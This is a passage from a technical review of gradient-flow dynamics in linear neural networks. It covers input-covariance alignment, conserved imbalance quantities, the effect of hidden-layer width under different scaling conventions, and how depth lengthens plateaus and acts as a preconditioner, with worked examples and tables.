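All of these formulas assume that the modes do not interact, which requires the input directions of Σyx to be principal axes of Σxx. In an appendix to their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues write this condition as Σxx = VDVᵀ, where the columns of V are these input directions and D is a diagonal matrix of variances, which can take any values. Whitened inputs satisfy the condition with D equal to the identity, and autoencoding satisfies it for any data.

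Saxe and colleagues needed the condition to explain why pretraining helps. Pretraining a linear network as an autoencoder aligns its weights with the principal axes of the inputs and brings the network's strength along each axis close to 1. If these axes are also the input directions of the later task, the network starts that task with its modes already separate and well past the plateau. Otherwise, it must first separate the modes.

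To check the condition on MNIST, they calculated the input directions of the digit classification task and expressed the input covariance in those directions. They plotted part of the resulting matrix and described it as approximately diagonal, unlike the covariance of the raw pixels. They then trained linear networks with 200 units in each hidden layer on the 50,000 training images. A network pretrained layer by layer learned faster than one started from random weights with standard deviation 0.01, even counting pretraining time. This supports the condition indirectly, although pretraining would also help a partly aligned task by making the initial weights larger.

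Gidel and colleagues allow the condition to hold only approximately. They add a mismatch of size ε to the input covariance and prove that the weights stay within ε·e^(ct²) of the aligned solution, for some constant c. They expect the mismatch to be small in classification, because there are far fewer classes than input dimensions and the two covariance matrices need to agree only on a small subspace. But the bound grows so quickly that it guarantees little about the end of a long plateau. Their result for the limit of vanishing initial weights requires ε to shrink faster than e^(−δ²).

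### Two correlated inputs

A small example shows what happens when the condition fails. Two inputs each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the target equals the first input, so the target weights are (1, 0). The input-output covariance is (1, 0.8), because the second input predicts the target well even though the correct solution does not use it. This vector is not parallel to either principal axis of the inputs, which are (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2.

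The weights of a one-layer network start at zero and first move along (1, 0.8). The irrelevant second weight grows to 0.34 by t = 1.4τ, then decays with a time constant of 5τ because correcting it requires moving along (1, −1), where the inputs vary little.

A balanced two-layer network makes a slightly larger error. Numerical integration of the flow, starting from a strength of 0.001 along (1, 0.8), gives a plateau and then a steep rise. At t = 3.7τ the irrelevant weight peaks at 0.37, while the relevant one has reached only 0.59. The loss has already fallen by 94 per cent, because the two inputs are so similar that either can substitute for the other. Both weights come within 0.05 of their targets only at about 14τ, compared with 4.9τ for uncorrelated inputs of the same variance.

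The correction is slow because the network in this example has to turn its overall weight vector w, and has to do so using the small differences between two similar inputs. Only the first layer can turn w, so the part of the gradient perpendicular to w is multiplied by |w|, the length of w. Both layers can lengthen w, so the part along w is multiplied by 2|w|. Near the solution, the remaining error decays with a time constant of 3.8τ.

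Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, analyse a general version of this problem, in which the inputs have high variance in one direction and the same low variance in all others. They prove that a two-layer network with one output, trained from small random weights, closely follows two equations in two variables, however many inputs it has. One variable measures the weight along Σyx, and the other the weight perpendicular to it, in the plane that contains Σyx and the target.

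In the early phase, the weight along Σyx follows the same sigmoid as a whitened mode, with the length of Σyx in place of s. For the two correlated inputs, this length is 1.28, and the sigmoid reaches half its height at 2.6τ. In the later phase, the weights turn towards the target over a time of order τ/λ₂, where λ₂ is the input variance along the perpendicular direction. In the example, λ₂ is 0.22, which gives 4.6τ, somewhat longer than the exact final time constant.

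Watanabe and colleagues simulated a network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units on 10,000 examples in which one input direction had 21 times the variance of the others. The predicted times matched the two stages in the simulated weights. The later stage disappears when the alignment condition holds, that is, when all variances are equal or the target lies exactly along or perpendicular to the high-variance direction.

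The results also show why high variance can look more helpful than it is. Increasing the variance of the strong direction, or moving the target closer to it, lengthens Σyx and speeds up the early phase. Moving the target closer also lowers λ₂, which slows the later phase. The loss still stays lower throughout training because the early phase removes more of it. Judged by the loss alone, the network seems to learn faster, although its weights may take longer to settle.

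The two-input example also gives a reason to read the MNIST plot cautiously. The example's input covariance, expressed along Σyx and the direction perpendicular to it, has diagonal entries of 1.78 and 0.22 and off-diagonal entries of 0.18. The off-diagonal entries are almost as large as the smaller variance, which is the relevant comparison for the later phase, but a plot of the matrix could still look approximately diagonal because 0.18 is small next to 1.78. A stricter test would compare each off-diagonal entry with the smaller of the two variances it connects.

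For general inputs, Min and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss's decay rate that does not require alignment and is proportional to the smallest nonzero input variance. Near the solution of the two-input example, the bound guarantees that the weight error has a time constant of at most 5τ, not far above the actual 3.8τ. The bound is much looser when the target depends only on high-variance directions, because it assumes that some of the remaining error lies along the lowest-variance direction.

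### One output or many

Uncorrelated inputs do not guarantee alignment. A network with one output has only one mode, whose input direction is that of Σyx. If the target depends on several uncorrelated inputs with different variances, Σyx generally does not lie along a principal axis, and the single mode has to combine these inputs.

Sharing a mode can change which input the network learns first. In the earlier comparison, one direction had λ = 10 and w* = 0.05, and the other had λ = 1 and w* = 1. If each has its own output, the balanced half-times are 3.89τ and 3.45τ, so the high-variance direction is learned second. If both feed a single output and the network starts with a total strength of 0.001 along Σyx, the half-times are about 1.9τ and 3.3τ, and the high-variance direction is learned first. The larger target drives the growth of an output weight that both directions use, which helps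 the direction with the small target leave the plateau sooner.

In the rich regime, s therefore sets the learning order among modes with separate output directions. Directions within a single mode share a multiplier, and variance again determines which of them finish first.

Wide networks with random initial weights behave in a similar way. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, study networks with one output and do not require the initial weights to be aligned with the task. For inputs with unequal variances and a small learning rate, they find that the error e_k along principal axis k approximately follows

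τ de_k/dt = −λ_k K(t) e_k,

where K(t) is the same for every axis. In the lazy regime K is constant. In the rich regime it grows as the weights grow, which speeds up every axis by the same factor. The logarithm of the remaining fraction of the error is proportional to λ_k in both regimes, so the network reduces the errors in order of input variance.

They use this equation to work out how the loss falls when the variances follow a power law, with many weak directions after a few strong ones. Suppose the loss of a lazy network falls as t^(−r). In the limit of infinite width, a network in the rich regime has the same exponent if r is at least 1. If r is below 1, its loss falls as t^(−2r/(1+r)), which is faster. For r = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so reducing the loss tenfold takes about 32 times as much training time instead of 100 times.

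The advantage is limited to hard tasks, where r is below 1, because their squared target weights add up to infinity. The sum is infinite because much of the target lies in directions where the inputs barely vary. The network's weights have to keep growing to fit more of the target, and K grows with them. When r is above 1, the sum is finite, K levels off, and the network eventually learns at lazy rates multiplied by a constant. Bordelon and Pehlevan obtained the same exponents for deeper networks, and their simulations agreed.

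### Where unequal variances come from

Measured inputs can have unequal variances even when the underlying variables are independent and equally variable, partly because the number of examples is limited. For P examples of n independent inputs with variance 1, Le Cun and colleagues give the range of sample variances along the principal axes as (1 − √(n/P))² to (1 + √(n/P))² when n and P are both large. With four examples per input, the range is 0.25 to 2.25, so a one-layer network takes nine times as long to learn the weakest direction as the strongest. With one example per input, the lower end reaches zero.

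They tested the consequences by training a single linear unit with 100 inputs on random data and counting how many examples it processed before its error came within 0.001 of the minimum. Training took longest when the dataset had about one example per input and was quickest when it had between four and five. Larger datasets narrow the range of variances, but each pass through them involves more examples. For two-layer networks, this means the formulas for whitened inputs are inexact on a random sample unless the experimenter whitens that sample or has many more examples than inputs.

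A nonzero mean is another source. If n independent inputs each have mean m and variance v, the average of xxᵀ, taken without subtracting the mean, has one eigenvalue close to nm² + v, along the direction in which all inputs rise together. The others stay near v. For 100 inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the eigenvalues are 25.25 and 0.25, a ratio of 101, and subtracting the mean removes the difference. In *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) used the eigenvalue distribution to justify centring the variables, and noted that their results apply to any symmetric matrix formed by summing outer products of random vectors.

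A nonzero input mean also increases λ without increasing s when the targets average to zero, because the mean then contributes nothing to Σyx. A one-layer network learns its weight along the direction of the mean about a hundred times faster than its other weights, but the larger λ barely speeds up learning in a balanced two-layer network with a separate output for that direction.

Atanasov and colleagues trained a nonlinear network, a two-layer ReLU network, on data with different spreads of input variance. They took 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and raised the variance along each principal axis to a power γ between 0 and 1. Values near 0 make the data almost white, and values near 1 leave them almost unchanged. On nearly white data, the loss followed a single sigmoid. On the original data, it fell over many time-scales, and the alignment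 between the network's tangent kernel and the targets kept changing as the loss fell. They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the training times cannot be compared with those under gradient flow.

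## How the width of the hidden layer enters the rate

The width h does not appear in any of the two-layer formulas so far. A decoupled start confines each mode to one direction in the space of hidden units, so the equations are the same for ten hidden units as for ten thousand. With random initial weights, a mode's incoming and outgoing weights are vectors with h entries that usually point in unrelated directions. Width affects the learning speed through the norms of these vectors and the angle between them.

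### A conservation law for weight vectors

Take one mode with whitened inputs, incoming weights a and outgoing weights b, both vectors of length h. The learned strength is u = a·b, and without crosstalk from other modes the flow is

τ da/dt = (s − u) b

τ db/dt = (s − u) a.

Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

τ d(a + b)/dt = (s − u)(a + b)

τ d(a − b)/dt = −(s − u)(a − b).

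Neither vector changes direction. Whenever a + b grows by some factor, a − b shrinks by the same factor, so the product of their squared lengths,

K = |a + b|² |a − b|²,

keeps its initial value throughout training.

The learned strength follows τ du/dt = (|a|² + |b|²)(s − u). Write T for |a|² + |b|², the total squared weight of the mode. Since |a + b|² = T + 2u and |a − b|² = T − 2u, the conserved product is K = T² − 4u², and therefore

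T = √(K + 4u²).

The remaining error decays at the instantaneous rate T/τ, or λT/τ if the inputs have variance λ along the mode. This is the earlier formula for two scalar weights, with d² replaced by K.

The two formulas agree because K contains the imbalance. Multiplying out the product gives

K = (|a|² − |b|²)² + 4(|a|²|b|² − u²).

The first term is the squared imbalance in length. The second measures misalignment and vanishes when a and b are parallel, as they always are with a single hidden unit. With more units, a mode can therefore avoid the plateau even when a and b have equal length. For example, with two hidden units, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the learned strength and the imbalance are both zero but √K is 2, so learning starts at once. For s = 1, it ends at a = (1.10, 0.46) and b = (0.46, 1.10), and the angle between the vectors falls from 90 to 45 degrees.

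Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solve this model for any width and any initial weights, with inputs that vary along one direction. Their squared learning speed is a sum of two terms, which in this notation are proportional to 4s² and K. They attribute the 4s² term, which depends on the target, to feature learning, and the K term, which depends on the initial weights, to kernel learning, their name for the lazy regime. Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, find a conserved quantity for the same model equal to K + 4s², which is the square of the final rate.

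### What random weights do to K

Suppose every weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance v. Each of the two vectors then has a squared length of about hv, and their dot product is only of order v√h. Both |a + b|² and |a − b|² are about 2hv, so

√K ≈ 2hv.

Nearly all of this comes from misalignment. With 1,000 hidden units and v = 0.0001, √K is about 0.2, while the typical difference between |a|² and |b|² is about 0.006.

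The table gives the rates and half-times for a mode with s = 1 as the hidden layer gets wider and the variance stays at 0.0001. The rates are in units of 1/τ, and the half-times are calculated as if the mode started at exactly zero.

| Width h | √K | Initial rate | Final rate | Half-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.64τ |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.01 | 1.45τ |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0.33τ |
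| 100,000 | 20 | 20 | 20.1 | 0.035τ |

As long as hv is much smaller than s, the final rate is about 2s/τ at any width, and extra units only shorten the plateau. The half-time is then approximately

(τ/2s) ln(2s/(hv)),

so making the layer ten times wider saves about 1.15τ/s. Once hv is well above s, the rate is proportional to the width throughout training. The change between the two regimes comes at a width of about s/v, which is 10,000 in this example.

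When the hidden layer is very wide, strong and weak modes learn at nearly the same rate, as in any lazy network. At a width of 100,000, the final rates for s = 4 and s = 1 are 21.5 and 20.1, compared with 8.0 and 2.0 at a width of 1,000.

These gains depend on the product hv, so the number of units matters only through that product. Ten units with v = 1 have the same typical √K as 100,000 units with v = 0.0001, and they learn the mode at about the same speed. If the variance is 1/h, hv stays constant as the layer gets wider, and every width has √K ≈ 2, a final rate of about 2.8 and a half-time of about 0.33τ. For a single mode, width therefore affects the speed only when the initialisation lets hv grow with it.

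The total also determines how far the weights move. When a and b have equal lengths, the cosine of the angle between them at the end of training is 2s divided by the final value of T. For s = 1, the cosine is 0.995 when √K is 0.2, so the vectors end up almost parallel, and 0.10 when √K is 20, so they remain nearly perpendicular. Xu and Ziyin trained networks with 10,000 hidden units and unit-variance weights, dividing the output by √h for lazy learning or by h for feature learning. They found qualitatively similar changes of angle in linear networks and in networks with ReLU, sigmoid and other nonlinear units.

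One benefit of width in this calculation is that it makes the initial total weight more predictable. With h hidden units, the weight varies between random draws by a fraction of about 1/√h, which is 32 per cent for ten units and 0.3 per cent for 100,000. This averaging over hidden units has a larger effect on networks with many modes, where the slowest direction of error can delay training.

### The imbalance matrix

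With n inputs and m outputs, a single number T no longer describes the speed. For whitened inputs, let E be the matrix of remaining errors, the target map minus W₂W₁. Under gradient flow it follows, whatever the initial weights,

τ dE/dt = −(W₂W₂ᵀE + EW₁ᵀW₁).

Under this equation, different parts of the error decay at different rates at each moment. Each rate is the sum of one squared singular value of W₁ and one squared singular value of W₂, so the slowest possible rate is the sum of the smallest squared singular value of each matrix.

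Min and colleagues bound this slowest rate using the imbalance matrix

D = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

an h × h matrix that gradient flow leaves unchanged. If the inputs vary along only r directions, the part of W₁ that acts on those directions takes the place of W₁. The matrix D then has at most r positive and at most m negative eigenvalues. Three numbers summarise them:

- The level of imbalance, Δ, is the r-th largest eigenvalue of D plus the m-th largest eigenvalue of −D, with any negative value replaced by zero.
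- The positive spread, Δ₊, is the difference between the largest and the r-th largest eigenvalue of D, with the same replacement.
- The negative spread, Δ₋, is the corresponding difference between the largest and the m-th largest eigenvalue of −D.

For a single mode, D is aaᵀ − bbᵀ. With two or more hidden units, its two eigenvalues of interest are (|a|² − |b|² ± √K)/2. One is positive or zero and the other is negative or zero, so the level Δ equals √K and both spreads are zero. Conservation of K is therefore a special case of conservation of D. Two layers of equal total weight can also have a large imbalance in the matrix sense, because their weights can point in different directions among the hidden units.

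The general bound states that the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, decays at a rate of at least

(λ_min/τ) [√((Δ₊ + Δ)² + 4σ_m²) − Δ₊ + √((Δ₋ + Δ)² + 4σ_r²) − Δ₋].

Here λ_min is the smallest nonzero input variance, and σ_m and σ_r are the m-th and r-th largest singular values of the product W₂W₁. Either is set to zero if the product has too few singular values to define it. For a single mode, the bracket reduces to 2√(K + 4u²), which is the exact rate for the squared error.

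The proof follows the scalar case. For two scalar weights a and b, the quantities d = a² − b² and u = ab determine a² = (√(d² + 4u²) + d)/2 and b² = (√(d² + 4u²) − d)/2. For matrices, the same quadratic equations become inequalities, which give lower bounds on the smallest squared singular value of each layer. The spreads appear because a few very large eigenvalues of D do not speed up learning in the slowest direction.

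The factor λ_min appears because input variance multiplies the rate along each direction, as it does for a single mode. Extra width and larger initial weights do not remove this dependence.

### Sufficient imbalance and sufficient margin

The two conditions that guarantee exponential convergence for a single mode have counterparts for whole matrices. For matrices, sufficient imbalance means Δ > 0. Since the bracket is always at least 2Δ, the excess loss then decays at a rate of at least 2λ_minΔ/τ throughout training.

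Sufficient margin means that the initial error is small compared with the weakest part of the target. For whitened inputs, the total size of the error matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) must be below the smallest singular value of the target map. The loss never rises under gradient flow, so the product W₂W₁ then can't come close to losing one of its modes. This condition is demanding. If the target has singular values 4 and 1, the total error must start below 1, so the network must already have learned more than three quarters of the strong mode. Min and colleagues note that random initial weights will, with high probability, have no margin, so in practice the guarantee has to come from imbalance.

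Random weights provide that imbalance if the layer is wide enough. With at least n + m hidden units, and inputs that vary in all n directions, D has n positive and m negative eigenvalues with probability one, so Δ is positive. When all weights are drawn with variance h^(−2α), where α is greater than ¼ and at most ½, Min and colleagues prove that Δ exceeds h^(1−2α) with high probability once h is large compared with n + m. For 20 inputs and five outputs, the proof requires several hundred hidden units. Guarantees of this kind require wider layers when the network is deeper.

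At α = ½, the variance is 1/h and the guaranteed level is 1 for any width. Width then ensures exponential convergence but does not increase the guaranteed rate. At α = 0.3, the level grows as h^0.4 because the total initial weight also grows with width.

Two experiments in the same paper separate total weight from width. In the first, networks of width 500 learned one output from 100 examples with whitened inputs. The standard deviations of the incoming and outgoing weights were 0.1 and 0.1 in one network, 0.5 and 0.02 in another, and 0.05 and 0.2 in the third. Their product was 0.01 in each case, so all three networks started with the same input-output map, but |a|² + |b|² was about 10, 125 and 21 respectively. Training was faster at higher levels of imbalance. A fourth network, with the same initial map and exactly balanced weights, was the slowest. This is direct evidence that initial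 weights can change the training speed at a fixed width. According to the paper, it does not show how to accelerate gradient descent in general, because every network used the same small step size.

In the other experiment, they varied the width from 30 to 1,000 on a problem with 20 inputs, and divided the output by a factor proportional to √h to keep its initial scale constant. At width 30, the loss decayed quickly at first and then more slowly, as the fast directions converged and the slow ones remained. At width 1,000, the decay rate hardly changed during training, and the bound 2Δ stayed close to the observed rate.

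Random matrix theory explains the difference. For large matrices of independent unit-variance weights, the squared singular values of W₁, divided by h, lie between (1 − √(n/h))² and (1 + √(n/h))². With 20 inputs, the range is about 0.03 to 3.3 at width 30 and 0.74 to 1.30 at width 1,000, and the average is 1 in both cases. Widening the layer while holding the total weight fixed therefore speeds up the slowest directions and slows down the fastest.

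Tarmoun, Franca and colleagues (2021) had already solved the two-layer flow exactly in *Understanding the Dynamics of Gradient Flow in Overparameterized Linear models*, using the conservation of D and without assuming small or balanced weights. They showed that convergence depends on the size of D and the spectrum of the data. Their explicit rate, as Min and colleagues restate it, applies when the inputs are whitened, h, r and m are equal, and D is d times the identity. The loss then eventually decays at a rate of at least 2√(d² + 4s_min²)/τ, where s_min is the weakest target strength. The general bound reproduces this result and is also needed for wide random networks, because when h exceeds r + m, D has zero eigenvalues and cannot be a nonzero multiple of the identity.

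### Faster flow without fewer steps

As with imbalance, a higher rate under gradient flow does not necessarily mean fewer steps of gradient descent, because the curvature at the solution rises with the rate. With the variance fixed at 0.0001, the final rate at width 100,000 is ten times the rate at width 1,000, but the largest stable step is ten times smaller. These effects cancel late in training, though the wider network still saves steps by skipping the plateau.

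*Linear Convergence of Gradient Descent for Finite Width Over-parametrized Linear Networks* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2023) extends the matrix bound to finite steps. It proves that the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per step at any finite width large enough for the network to represent the target, if the initial weights have sufficient imbalance or margin and the step size is small enough. Finite steps do not preserve D exactly, so much of the proof bounds how far it drifts.

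Xu and colleagues also compared their two-layer guarantee with the standard one for a one-layer network. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest input variance. The one-layer guarantee is that each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 1/κ, and they proved that the two-layer guarantee is never better than this. With κ = 100, neither network is guaranteed more than a 1 per cent reduction per step. Under gradient flow, by contrast, a sufficiently large imbalance can make the two-layer network faster than the one-layer network. Xu and colleagues compared bounds rather than measured speeds, and they leave open how tight their own bound is.

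*A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (Xu, Min and colleagues, 2025) covers general strongly convex losses as well as the squared loss. Near a solution, its guaranteed rate differs from the one-layer rate by at most a factor of a condition number, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest rate that the two weight matrices allow at the start. In earlier guarantees, this factor was the square of the condition number.

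By the random matrix estimate, the condition number falls towards one as the hidden layer widens. For 20 inputs, five outputs and weights of equal variance in both layers, it is about 14 at width 30, 1.5 at width 1,000 and 1.04 at width 100,000. A very wide network with large total weight therefore behaves like a one-layer network whose learning rate has been multiplied by 2hv. Xu and colleagues likewise state that a suitable initialisation brings the condition number arbitrarily close to one. By this measure, increasing the width removes a penalty of having two layers but adds no speed beyond the one-layer rate.

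### Three scaling conventions

"Wider networks train faster" is true or false depending on what the experimenter holds fixed as the layer grows. Three conventions are common.

Under standard scaling, the variance of each weight is one over the number of inputs to its layer, and the learning rate does not depend on width. For n whitened inputs, |a|² is about h/n and |b|² is about 1, so √K is about 1 + h/n. The rate grows with width, almost entirely because of the large incoming weights.

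Kernel scaling, also known as neural-tangent parameterisation, uses weights of variance 1 and divides the output by √h, again with a fixed learning rate. Mean-field scaling divides the output by h instead and multiplies the learning rate by h. For the networks considered here, it matches the maximal-update parameterisation, or µP, which practitioners use to reuse settings from small models in large ones.

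One formula covers the last two. Following Bordelon and Pehlevan, divide the output by hγ₀ and multiply the learning rate by hγ₀², where γ₀ is a richness parameter. The learned strength is now u = a·b/(hγ₀). Each weight's gradient gains a factor of 1/(hγ₀), so the error decays at the rate

hγ₀² · (|a|² + |b|²)/(hγ₀)² · 1/τ = (|a|² + |b|²)/(hτ).

For unit-variance weights √K is about 2h, and a·b equals hγ₀u. Putting these into the conservation law gives |a|² + |b|² = 2h√(1 + γ₀²u²), so the rate is

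2√(1 + γ₀²u²)/τ.

The rate starts near 2/τ if u starts near zero, and ends at 2√(1 + γ₀²s²)/τ. Mean-field scaling keeps γ₀ constant, so the final rate does not depend on width. Kernel scaling sets γ₀ = 1/√h, so the final rate is 2√(1 + s²/h)/τ and falls towards 2/τ as the layer gets wider.

The table gives typical final rates for s = 1, in units of 1/τ, with γ₀ = 1 for mean-field scaling and 100 inputs for standard scaling.

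| Convention | h = 10 | h = 1,000 | h = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed variance, v = 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Standard | 2.3 | 11 | 1,000 |
| Kernel | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean-field | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The slowdown under kernel scaling is easier to see for a strong mode. With s = 10, the final rate falls from 6.6 at width 10 to 2.8 at width 100 and 2.0 at width 10,000. The narrow network is closer to the rich regime, where T rises during training, and the wide one is in the lazy regime.

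The convention includes the learning-rate factor as well as the output factor. Dividing the output by h without changing the learning rate gives a final rate of 2.8/h for s = 1, so training slows in proportion to the width. Min and colleagues describe the same equivalence in terms of weight variance. A network with weights of variance h^(−2α) follows the same path as one with unit-variance weights and an output factor of h^(−2α), but moves along it h^(2α) times as fast. Setting α = ¼ gives the output factor of kernel scaling, and α = ½ gives that of mean-field scaling.

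### What remains when the scaling is right

Mean-field scaling removes the effect of width on a single mode, but Bordelon and Pehlevan find in both theory and simulations that wider networks still train faster under it. Their theory describes randomly initialised networks of any depth in the limit where the width, the number of inputs and the number of examples are all large and in fixed proportion, so the relevant measure of width is h/n, the number of hidden units per input. Under kernel scaling, wider networks can train more slowly, as in the one-mode formula.

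In a two-layer network with one output, the remaining benefit of width comes from faster learning in the slowest directions. Suppose all weights have variance 1/h, which is equivalent to mean-field scaling with γ₀ = 1, and the n inputs are whitened. At the start of training, the error decays at rates |b|² + μ, where |b|² is about 1 and μ runs over the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁. These rates range from about 1 to 5 when h = n, from 1.25 to 3.25 when h = 4n, and from 1.81 to 2.21 when h = 100n. Increasing the width beyond h = n therefore speeds up the slowest directions by at most a factor of two, and most of that gain is reached by h = 100n.

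Narrow networks also begin with a larger error. The random initial weights compute a linear map whose weight vector has a squared length of about n/h. If the target weights have length 1, a network with h = n/2 starts with about three times the excess loss of a network whose output is zero. With h = 100n, it starts with about 1 per cent more. Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula for the test loss has a corresponding term, a variance due to limited width that is proportional to n/(hγ₀²). A separate limited-width term, proportional to n/(hγ₀), enters the activity of the first hidden layer. Its effects pass through the other layers and slow learning in the whole network.

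Both corrections vanish as h/n grows, so under mean-field scaling the loss curves converge to a limit. Increasing the width from n/2 to 4n clearly speeds up learning, but increasing it from 100n to 1,000n speeds it up very little.

The choice of scaling also affects comparisons that tune the learning rate separately for each width. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the best learning rate rises with width under kernel scaling and stays roughly constant under mean-field scaling. They attribute the rise to the tangent kernel, which changes more slowly in wider networks under kernel scaling. Using one learning rate for all widths can therefore disadvantage wide networks under kernel scaling, in addition to the slowdown in the flow itself.

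Limited width can also slow learning more as training continues. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that, when input variances follow a power law, the loss of a finite-width network tracks the infinite-width loss for a time and then falls more slowly. A width that is large enough early in training may therefore be too small later, when the remaining error lies in many low-variance input directions.

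## Adding layers, and the width that deep networks need

In a two-layer network, the gradient for each weight contains one other weight as a factor, and with L weight matrices it contains L − 1. Small weights therefore grow far more slowly in a deeper network, while large ones can change faster. Depth can lengthen or shorten training, depending on the initial weights and, when these are random, on the width of the layers.

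### The mode equation for L weight matrices

Saxe and colleagues extend the decoupled start to any depth by choosing initial weights so that the output directions of each layer are the input directions of the next. A mode then passes through L scalar weights a₁, …, a_L, and its learned strength u is their product. Gradient flow gives

τ daᵢ/dt = (u/aᵢ)(s − λu),

where u/aᵢ is the product of all the other weights. The squares aᵢ² all change at the same rate, so the differences between them stay fixed, as in a two-layer network. By the product rule,

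τ du/dt = (Σᵢ u²/aᵢ²)(s − λu).

If the weights are balanced, each equals u^(1/L) and each of the L terms in the sum equals u^(2−2/L). The mode equation becomes

τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − λu).

Setting L = 1 or L = 2 gives the one-layer and balanced two-layer equations.

While u is small, λu is negligible and the growth of u depends on the power 2 − 2/L. At L = 2 the power is 1, so u grows exponentially and the plateau lengthens only with the logarithm of 1/u₀. For L of 3 or more the power exceeds 1, and integrating the equation gives a plateau of about

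τ u₀^(−(1−2/L)) / ((L − 2)s).

For u₀ = 0.001 and s = 1, this is 10τ at L = 3. The exact half-time is 9.1τ, compared with 3.45τ at L = 2. Reducing u₀ to 0.000001 raises the half-time to 6.9τ at L = 2 and 99τ at L = 3.

The power law also spreads the modes further apart in time. With three layers and u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 1 takes 3.9 times as long to reach half its strength as a mode with s = 4, compared with 3.3 times as long with two layers.

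### A slow start and a fast finish

Near the solution, the remaining error of a balanced mode decays at the rate Lλw*^(2−2/L)/τ. For λ = w* = 1, the final time constant is τ/L, so each extra layer shortens it. The next table compares this time constant with the half-time for u₀ = 0.001.

| Weight matrices L | Half-time | Final time constant | Half-time in units of the final time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
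| 1 | 0.69τ | 1.00τ | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.45τ | 0.50τ | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9.1τ | 0.33τ | 27 |
| 4 | 15.5τ | 0.25τ | 62 |
| 8 | 29.8τ | 0.125τ | 238 |
| 100 | 8.9τ | 0.01τ | 893 |

The deeper network's fast finish rarely makes up for its slow start. In this example, the three-layer network overtakes the one-layer network at about t = 14τ, when both are within about 10⁻⁶ of the target. It overtakes the two-layer network at about 21τ, when both are within 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic.

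A small target weight also removes the fast convergence at the end of learning. For λ = 1 and w* = 0.1, the final rate is 1/τ with one layer, 0.2/τ with two and 0.14/τ with three. Three balanced layers have a higher final rate than one layer only if w* is above about 0.44.

The half-times in the table rise to a peak of 32τ at 11 weight matrices and then fall. This happens because every network starts from the same end-to-end strength, so deeper networks start with larger weights in each layer. At L = 100, each weight starts at 0.93. If every weight starts at 0.1 instead, the half-time is 2.3τ at L = 2, 9.1τ at L = 3, 50τ at L = 4 and about 167,000τ at L = 8. Training time therefore grows exponentially with depth when every layer starts with the same small weights.

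The plateau also requires at least two small weights. Each term in the sum Σᵢ u²/aᵢ² leaves out one weight, so if only one weight is small, the term without it is large from the start. A three-layer mode that starts with weights 0.001, 1 and 1 has the same initial strength as one that starts with three weights of 0.1, but its half-time is 0.53τ instead of 9.1τ. For whole matrices, Wendin and Altafini give a guaranteed exponential rate based on the imbalances between successive layers. The guarantee requires the layers to widen up to some point in the network and narrow after it, and the imbalance matrices to have enough positive or negative eigenvalues. Without such conditions, their bound depends on the path that the weights take during training, which makes it hard to use.

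### Learning rates that shrink with depth

As L goes to infinity with u₀ fixed, the half-time under gradient flow goes to zero. Saxe and colleagues point out that this result depends on treating time as continuous. The curvature of the loss at the solution is Lλw*^(2−2/L), so for whitened inputs and large L the best learning rate falls roughly as 1/(Ls²).

With such a learning rate, the number of steps is proportional to the last column of the table, which rises with depth toward a finite limit. For very large L, the half-time in these units is about s/u₀ plus a logarithmic term, or 1,005 in the example. An infinitely deep network therefore needs only finitely more steps than a shallow one, provided u₀ does not shrink as layers are added.

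The delay, though finite, can be long when the initial mode strength u₀ is small. From u₀ = 0.001, the infinitely deep network takes about 145 times as many steps as the two-layer one to reach half strength, compared with fewer than five times as many from u₀ = 0.1. Saxe and colleagues therefore conclude that large initial mode strengths are crucial for training deep networks quickly.

They tested the prediction on MNIST by training linear networks of 15 depths, from 3 to 100 layers of units (2 to 99 weight matrices), with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Every network had a decoupled start with u₀ = 0.001. At each depth they tried 20 learning rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ and kept the one that brought the training error below a fixed threshold in the fewest iterations. That number levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/L. They counted iterations rather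 than computing time, and each iteration takes longer in a deeper network.

### Depth as a preconditioner

The mode equation describes one mode at a time and applies only to the squared loss. Arora and colleagues track how the whole end-to-end map evolves under any differentiable loss, and show that balanced layers change the direction of each update as well as its size.

For a network with one output, let w be the vector of end-to-end weights and |w| its length. Let g be the gradient that a one-layer network would have at w, and let g∥ be the part of g that points along w. Then

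τ dw/dt = −|w|^(2−2/L) [g + (L − 1) g∥].

A one-layer network would follow −g. The extra layers therefore act as a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each update. The factor |w|^(2−2/L) increases the step size as the weights grow. The second term makes movement along w L times as fast as movement that changes its direction. If training starts near zero, w is the total movement so far, so the preconditioner speeds up movement in the direction training has already taken. Arora and colleagues compare this to momentum, a method that adds a fraction of earlier updates to each new one.

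With several outputs, let uᵢ be the learned strength of direction i. The preconditioner multiplies the part of the gradient that connects input direction j to output direction i by

Σ_k uᵢ^(2(L−k)/L) uⱼ^(2(k−1)/L), with k running from 1 to L.

For i = j the sum is Lu^(2−2/L), the factor in the mode equation. Suppose a three-layer network has learned one direction to strength 1 and another to strength 0.001. The factor is 3 for the first direction, 0.0003 for the second, and 1.01 for the crosstalk between them. The network can therefore correct crosstalk involving a learned direction thousands of times faster than it can begin to learn a new one.

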